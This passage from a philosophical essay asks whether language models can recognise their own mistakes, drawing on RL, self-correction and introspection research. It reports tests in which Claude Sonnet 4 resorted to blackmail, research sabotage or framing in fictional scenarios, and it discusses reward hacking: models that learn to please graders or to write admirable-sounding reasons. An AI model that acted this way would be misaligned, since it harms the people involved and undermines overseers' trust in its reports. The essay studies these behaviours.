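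The essay *Physics of RL* builds a toy model of this kind and finds a regular trade-off, in which more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reasoning about reward. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and test it on several models and training methods.

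Variety in training is also the usual remedy for the CoinRun problem, because habits like running to the right fail as soon as the coin moves. Working out what the grader wants still works when the task changes. So does trying to do what the user asked, and the sum above would come out the same for that approach if graders always rewarded it. Variety by itself therefore favours both approaches over narrow habits, but it doesn't favour learning the standard over learning what earns reward. The two approaches diverge when the grader is wrong, and the update then favours the model that followed the grader.

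### Conduct with reasons and without

Hoffman thought that children learn more from a parent who points out whom they have hurt than from one who only punishes them. Anthropic has made a roughly similar comparison with its Claude models. Some of its tests put a model in a fictional situation where it can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22 per cent of the time.

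The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples by instructing the model to think carefully about honesty, openness and the role of AI, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant also resisted in these examples, but it usually discussed why giving in would be wrong. After training on the best set, misbehaviour fell to about 3 per cent. Using roughly equal numbers of examples from each set gave similar results.

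Both sets of examples showed the right conduct, so conduct alone doesn't explain the difference. But the examples with reasons may have differed in other ways, such as tone or how strongly they suggested a decent character. And since the tests resembled the training examples, a model could have learned to produce a moral discussion whenever a prompt contained a temptation.

A second set of examples deals with part of this worry. In these, the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant has nothing to gain and only has to answer. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour to around 1 per cent, the same level as training on the largest set of temptations, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model had been trained to judge what other people should do, and it then behaved better itself when it could send emails and operate software. Similarly, a child might learn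 from her brother's mistake about the green sock to check her own.

Most of the improvement depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing these examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training, so not just any practice at giving advice works. The rewriting may have changed what the advice recommended as well as the reasons it gave, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

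Training on conduct also left Claude's good behaviour dependent on context. The earlier safety training was almost entirely conversations, and it carried over poorly to tasks in which the model used software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the conversations improved its behaviour in the tests, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. In one test, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name should not have mattered if the model had learned that sabotage is wrong, so it seems to have learned partly how a character called Claude behaves in a chat.

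Most of these experiments trained models on examples because that is quicker to repeat. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same situations in reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, to similar effect. But reinforcement learning then requires a grader to score the reasons, and the grader can only reward reasoning that looks good to it. The model could then learn to write admirable reasons the way o3 learned to keep promises. The reasons in these experiments were also the explanations the model gave to users. The developers had switched off its private reasoning, so nobody knows whether the explanations produced the model's behaviour or only accompanied it.

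If the rewarded conduct is varied enough, the effects of reward can extend further beyond the rewarded cases than the first experiment suggests. OpenAI built realistic conversations about health, law, education and other subjects, each of which put a trait such as honesty, fairness or openness to correction under some pressure. It rewarded a model for showing these traits, and the model then did better than a comparison model on most of a set of more than 50 other tests. But a model that had learned to please graders would also behave well across many tests, and graders scored these tests too.

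Developers can also give a model reasons by training it on documents about them. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents discussing Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well and explain themselves. The rate of blackmail dropped from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't about blackmail, and the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success. Documents about badly behaved AI made the company's model worse in closely related situations, but this effect mostly disappeared after the model was trained in reasoning. In more realistic tests, documents about good and bad AI had much the same effect. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and nobody has yet worked out which of these differences matters.

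Even where the documents worked, the model didn't fully adopt their content. Kutasov and colleagues asked their trained models questions about values, phrased either as "What does Claude think?" or as "What do you think?" The answers fitted the constitution better when the question was about Claude. More examples of good answers didn't close the gap, and it was still there in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that never used blackmail in the company's tests.

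## Can a language model recognise its own mistakes in Davidson's sense?

A language model is a hard case for Davidson's tests, which separate a child who can explain her mistakes from an animal that only changes its behaviour. His octopus can't comment on its choice of the V, and his mouse has only one word. A language model can write that it thought an animal was a cow because a hedge hid half of it, which is the sort of remark Davidson accepted as a sign that a child understands error. But it can do this before anyone has rewarded it, because it has learned from millions of other people's admissions of error, and it might produce one without having noticed a mistake.

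### What conversation leaves out

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator types questions to a hidden person and a hidden computer, and the computer does well if the interrogator often takes it for the person. Davidson discussed this test in "Turing's Test" (1990). He had no objection to the idea of a thinking machine, and wrote that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what people can be made of but still think his friend was a person. In "What Thought Requires" he added that the hard part, for philosophy, is to say what would show that someone had built a thinking machine. He agreed with Turing that a human interpreter has to be the judge, but thought Turing had hidden too much from the judge.

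Davidson says that if a computer answers in perfect English and its answers fit together sensibly, somebody's knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible. But that knowledge may be the programmer's. If the programmer has only linked words to other words, the answers mean something to us, but the computer means nothing by them. To find out whether the computer means anything, the judge has to see how its words vary with the things around it, so it can't be hidden behind a screen.

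Davidson thinks even that isn't enough, because what a speaker means depends on how she came to use the word. Suppose somebody has met only "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't, and has learned to call them "dogs". When she meets a real dog she says "That's a dog", as we would, but Davidson holds that her word applies to cogs, so she has made a mistake. The same goes for a computer whose camera and program make it say "That's a dog" in front of a dog. We can take the usual history for granted with people, but we would have to watch a machine for long enough to see some history, and Davidson admitted that it is unclear exactly what kind of history thought requires.

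Another of Davidson's requirements is that anything with one belief must have a great many others. In "Representation and Interpretation", also from 1990, he considers a computer that can tell us when Alitalia's Tuesday flight leaves Turin for London. The computer doesn't know this itself, because it has no idea what flights, Turin or Tuesdays are. This was a good reason to deny beliefs to the computers of 1990, but it is a much weaker reason to deny them to a current language model, which can explain what a flight is, what might delay it and how to get to the airport. The requirement about history is now the more serious obstacle.

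### Second-hand dogs

Davidson says that a thought about squid must "somehow" trace back to squid. A model's training text does trace back to squid, through the people who saw them and wrote about them. People rely on such links too, since most of us know of Aristotle only through what others have said. Kripke explained how names refer by chains of this kind, in which each speaker picks up a name from another. The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that a language model's names refer in the same way, through the people whose writing it learned from. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the model belongs to any such chain, and argues that its outputs get their meaning from the intentions behind its design. The model would then be much like Davidson's programmed computer, whose words had a meaning only because of somebody else.

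Davidson thinks that understanding a language requires many connections between words and experiences. Learning some words from other people seems harmless for someone who has also seen plenty of things for herself. A person who reads about squid, for example, has at least seen other animals. But a model trained only on text is connected to experience just through other people's words.

Many current models also learn from images, and a photograph of a dog exists because a dog stood in front of a camera. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), Arai and Tsugawa relate this to Brandom's distinction between "hyper-inferentialism" and "strong" inferentialism. According to hyper-inferentialism, inferences between sentences are enough to give them meaning. Strong inferentialism, which Brandom defends, also takes into account what speakers perceive and do. Arai and Tsugawa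 think a text-only model may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, whereas a model that also processes images could fit the strong version.

Tools bring a model into closer contact with the world. If it writes a program, runs it and reads the error message, it has acted and found out the result. When a user shows the model a photograph, the model says the animal is a cow, and the user replies that it is a bull, the user, the model and the animal form something like Davidson's triangle.

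During training, however, rewards change the model's parameters, but the model normally keeps no record of the occasions when it was rewarded. In conversation, it has a record of what it wrote and how the user replied, but its parameters stay the same, so the correction is lost by the next conversation unless somebody stores it or trains the model on it. A child who hears "That's a bull" can keep both the new habit and, for a while, the memory of having been wrong.

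Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply several theories of representation to language models and conclude that the models have robust internal representations. They reject the objection that a model's words have no connection to things, but leave open whether models have the dispositions to act that go with beliefs and desires. The objection from history doesn't clearly exclude a model that has cameras, tools and users who answer back. But such a history would only help settle what the model's words are about. The dog has dealt with the sofa and its owner for years, and that hasn't obviously given it the idea of a mistake.

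### "Wait, wait"

The best-known evidence that reward might supply this idea comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a model that predicts text, without giving it worked examples to copy. They rewarded it only for correct final answers and for setting out its work in the required format. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning grew longer and included more checking, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more. Partway through solving an equation, one version wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the beginning.

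Nobody had told the model that anything was wrong, and it had not yet given an answer that could earn or lose a reward. It resembles Ryle's mountaineer in this respect, who shifts his weight before the ledge gives way. If reward alone had produced this behaviour, it would be a counterexample to Davidson's view.

But the behaviour was there before the reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but this didn't necessarily make its answers more accurate. They also found a flaw in the training method that could explain some of the extra length. The method spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its words, so it discourages long wrong answers less than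 short ones. If the penalty is 1, each word of a 100-word answer loses 0.01, while each word of a 1,000-word answer loses only 0.001. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI found that models could correct faulty reasoning even earlier, while they were still learning to predict text.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reward training to a model that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18. In OLMo-3, its use rose from 0.04 to 4.03 times per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one) during a stage of training on text that included written-out reasoning. Reward training later raised it to about 12.7. Kou and colleagues also taught the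 word to a different model with 512 examples and then trained that model by reward. The word vanished, while accuracy rose from 41 to 77.6 per cent.

Reward therefore led one model to write "wait" much more often and another to stop writing it, and both got better at mathematics. A model can recheck its work without writing the word. Some models learned to write "wait" from text written by DeepSeek's reward-trained models, so reward may have contributed at an earlier stage. Still, none of these experiments shows reward creating the idea of a mistake in a model that had never read about mistakes.

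Kou and colleagues tested what "wait" indicates by giving OLMo-3 pieces of correct reasoning and copies with a wrong sum inserted. They counted how often the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

| | After a wrong sum | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reward training | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The model responds to errors, and reward made it respond to more of them. But if one passage in ten contains an error, then out of 1,000 passages, "wait" will follow about 74 of the 100 wrong ones and 229 of the 900 right ones, so only about a quarter of its appearances will mark a real mistake. The model may still have the idea of error, since careful people also check sums that turn out to be right, so we have to look at what it does after writing "wait". Kou and colleagues cite research which found that when models keep checking after reaching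 an answer, they mostly just confirm it.

### Other people's slips and one's own

Whether a model corrects an error can depend on who seems to have made it. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui compared how models handle the same error in a user's message and in their own answer. On average, they failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. For Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, the figure was 41.4 per cent. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" reduced the average by 89.3 per cent, which would bring it to about 7 per cent.

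The models evidently knew enough to catch these errors. Tsui suggests that they had seen too few examples of people correcting themselves, and therefore rarely produced words like "wait" after a mistake of their own. People, too, spot other people's misprints more easily than their own, so the result doesn't prove that a model can't think of itself as mistaken. But we can't give the model full credit for the corrections it makes after "Wait", because the experimenter supplied the suspicion that something was wrong.

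Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to review their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. Some of the questions were SAT problems, in which the model has to mark each of a set of statements true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. Other questions were multiple-choice and came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which the answer changed for better or worse.

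| | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 17.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert questions | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 10.6 | 9.3 |

When asked to look again, Claude Haiku corrected about 74 per cent of its wrong SAT answers and changed none of its right ones. A child counting by twos passes a similar test if her teacher frowns at every answer and she changes only the wrong ones. Gemini did much worse on the expert questions, where it changed 27 per cent of its right answers and corrected only 16 per cent of its wrong ones. The request to look again seems to have led it to change answers whether or not they were wrong.

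When a SAT answer breaks one of the conditions, that counts against the answer just as a missing udder counts against "cow", and the model can find the error without anyone's disapproval. This is closer to Davidson's requirement than anything the pigeons did. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that nobody had rewarded the model for this sort of checking, but developers often train models with rewards on problems with checkable answers.

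A low rate of repair is also hard to interpret. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. Li's explanation is that the stronger model had already avoided the shallow errors, so only the deep ones were left.

### What goes on inside

A model's explanation of its error may also have little to do with how it performs. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared six leading models' explanations of an error with the same models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the explanations could fail to match the performance. When Davidson's child says that the hedge hid half the cow, we can check her explanation by watching whether she looks behind the next hedge. A model's explanation likewise needs support from what the model does in similar cases.

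Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour as evidence, while David Lewis's version allows any physical fact about the creature. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found internal evidence of this kind in patterns of activity that distinguish contexts where a model reflects on its reasoning from those where it doesn't, even in models that rarely write out their reflection.

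An experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), comes closest to Davidson's question. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied that it was an accident. In other trials, Lindsey also added the activity pattern that represents "bread" to the model's processing of the text before the answer. The model then tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes gave a reason for it. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's judgement depended partly on its earlier internal state.

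This helps make sense of the idea of a mistake from the model's own point of view. But "bread" was a slip, a word that didn't match what the model had been about to say, and recognising a slip is different from recognising that one believed something false. The ability was also unreliable. When Lindsey planted a concept and asked models whether they noticed anything unusual, even the best one detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

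### Who holds the model to its word?

If a model's words have no meaning, it can't have said anything false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words are meaningless because words have literal meaning only when certain intentions lie behind them, and models can't plausibly have such intentions. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks it is a mistake to judge a model's words by the standards for having thoughts, because words can get their meaning from an existing language, whatever goes on inside the thing that produces them. On Grindrod's view, a model could therefore write something false without knowing it was false, which is how Davidson saw the engineer's robot.

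*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the puzzle about plus and quus to language models. It argues that a model's correct use of a word in cases close to its training text doesn't justify expecting the word to keep its meaning in cases far from that text. This is a good reason to test models on unusual cases, but it doesn't show that a model is worse off than Jones, because Kripke's sceptic raises the same doubt about her.

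Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's answers to determine its rewards. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the view, which it attributes to Gubelmann, that this training brings models into some norm-governed practices. It describes the change in a model's parameters as "mechanistic optimisation", with no reflective acceptance or rejection, and adds that a model that writes "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment that it is prepared to defend.

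The point about mechanism would also count against a child, whose first words result from changes in her brain that she doesn't reflect on. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes a passage in which Sellars describes the relevant patterns as ones that somebody has "selectively reinforced". The point about commitment is better, because for Sellars and Brandom what matters is what the speaker can go on to do with her words.

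Brandom compares conversation to keeping score of what each speaker has committed herself to and is entitled to say. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that only participants who hold each other accountable can keep such a score, and that language models contribute to conversation without taking part in this mutual accountability. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad turns Brandom's idea into a test and applies it to an answer from Claude about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The test is whether the model loses its entitlement to a claim when something incompatible with it comes up, and then repairs or withdraws the claim.

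Within a conversation, a model can do something like retracting a mistaken claim. If it has written that all birds fly and the user mentions penguins, it can withdraw the claim and whatever it inferred from it. But it may make the same claim to someone else the next day, and the earlier retraction does not bind it. This is a good reason to doubt that models undertake commitments as people do, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can recognise a mistake. A person with severe amnesia could also fail to stand by yesterday's retraction, even though she fully understood when she made it that she had been wrong.

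*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports that artificial agents with no initial language developed a regular system of signals through reinforcement learning. It concludes that whether they follow a rule or merely accord with it depends on one's philosophical commitments. But observation may also help answer the question. Three-year-olds objected when a puppet broke the rules of a game he had said he would play, and an experimenter could similarly observe what the agents do when a partner misuses a signal.

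### Evidence for and against

Experimenters could run similar tests on language models. In each test, a model that recognises its mistakes should behave differently from one that has only learned how people talk about mistakes.

| Test | Evidence of recognition | Evidence of trained talk |
|---|---|---|
| A user objects to its answers, rightly or wrongly | It gives up the wrong answers and keeps the right ones | It gives way, or refuses to, in both cases |
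| It discovers one mistake | It withdraws what it had inferred, and looks for similar mistakes in unfamiliar tasks | It changes only the sentence in question |
| It learns from documents that graders dislike admissions of error | It still reports the mistakes it finds | It stops reporting them |
| Researchers alter its internal record of what it had concluded | Its view of whether it was wrong changes to match | Its view stays the same |

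The third test uses the method that Højmark and colleagues applied to promises. If the model stopped reporting its mistakes, its earlier admissions would lose much of their value as evidence, although it might still notice its mistakes and hide them, as people sometimes do.

A model could pass every test in the table and still have learned the idea of error from human writing. To test whether reward can teach that idea, researchers would have to remove all talk of mistakes from the training text, reward only correct answers, and see whether the model came to distinguish what had seemed right from what was right. The closest case so far is the one exception among the 18 that Kou and colleagues examined. Before reward training, that model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. Afterwards it wrote it about 126 times in the same amount of text, mostly in remarks such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy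 here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent, because the developers had increased the share of reasoning and synthetic text in the original training. The developers' report doesn't make clear whether that text included examples of models correcting themselves.
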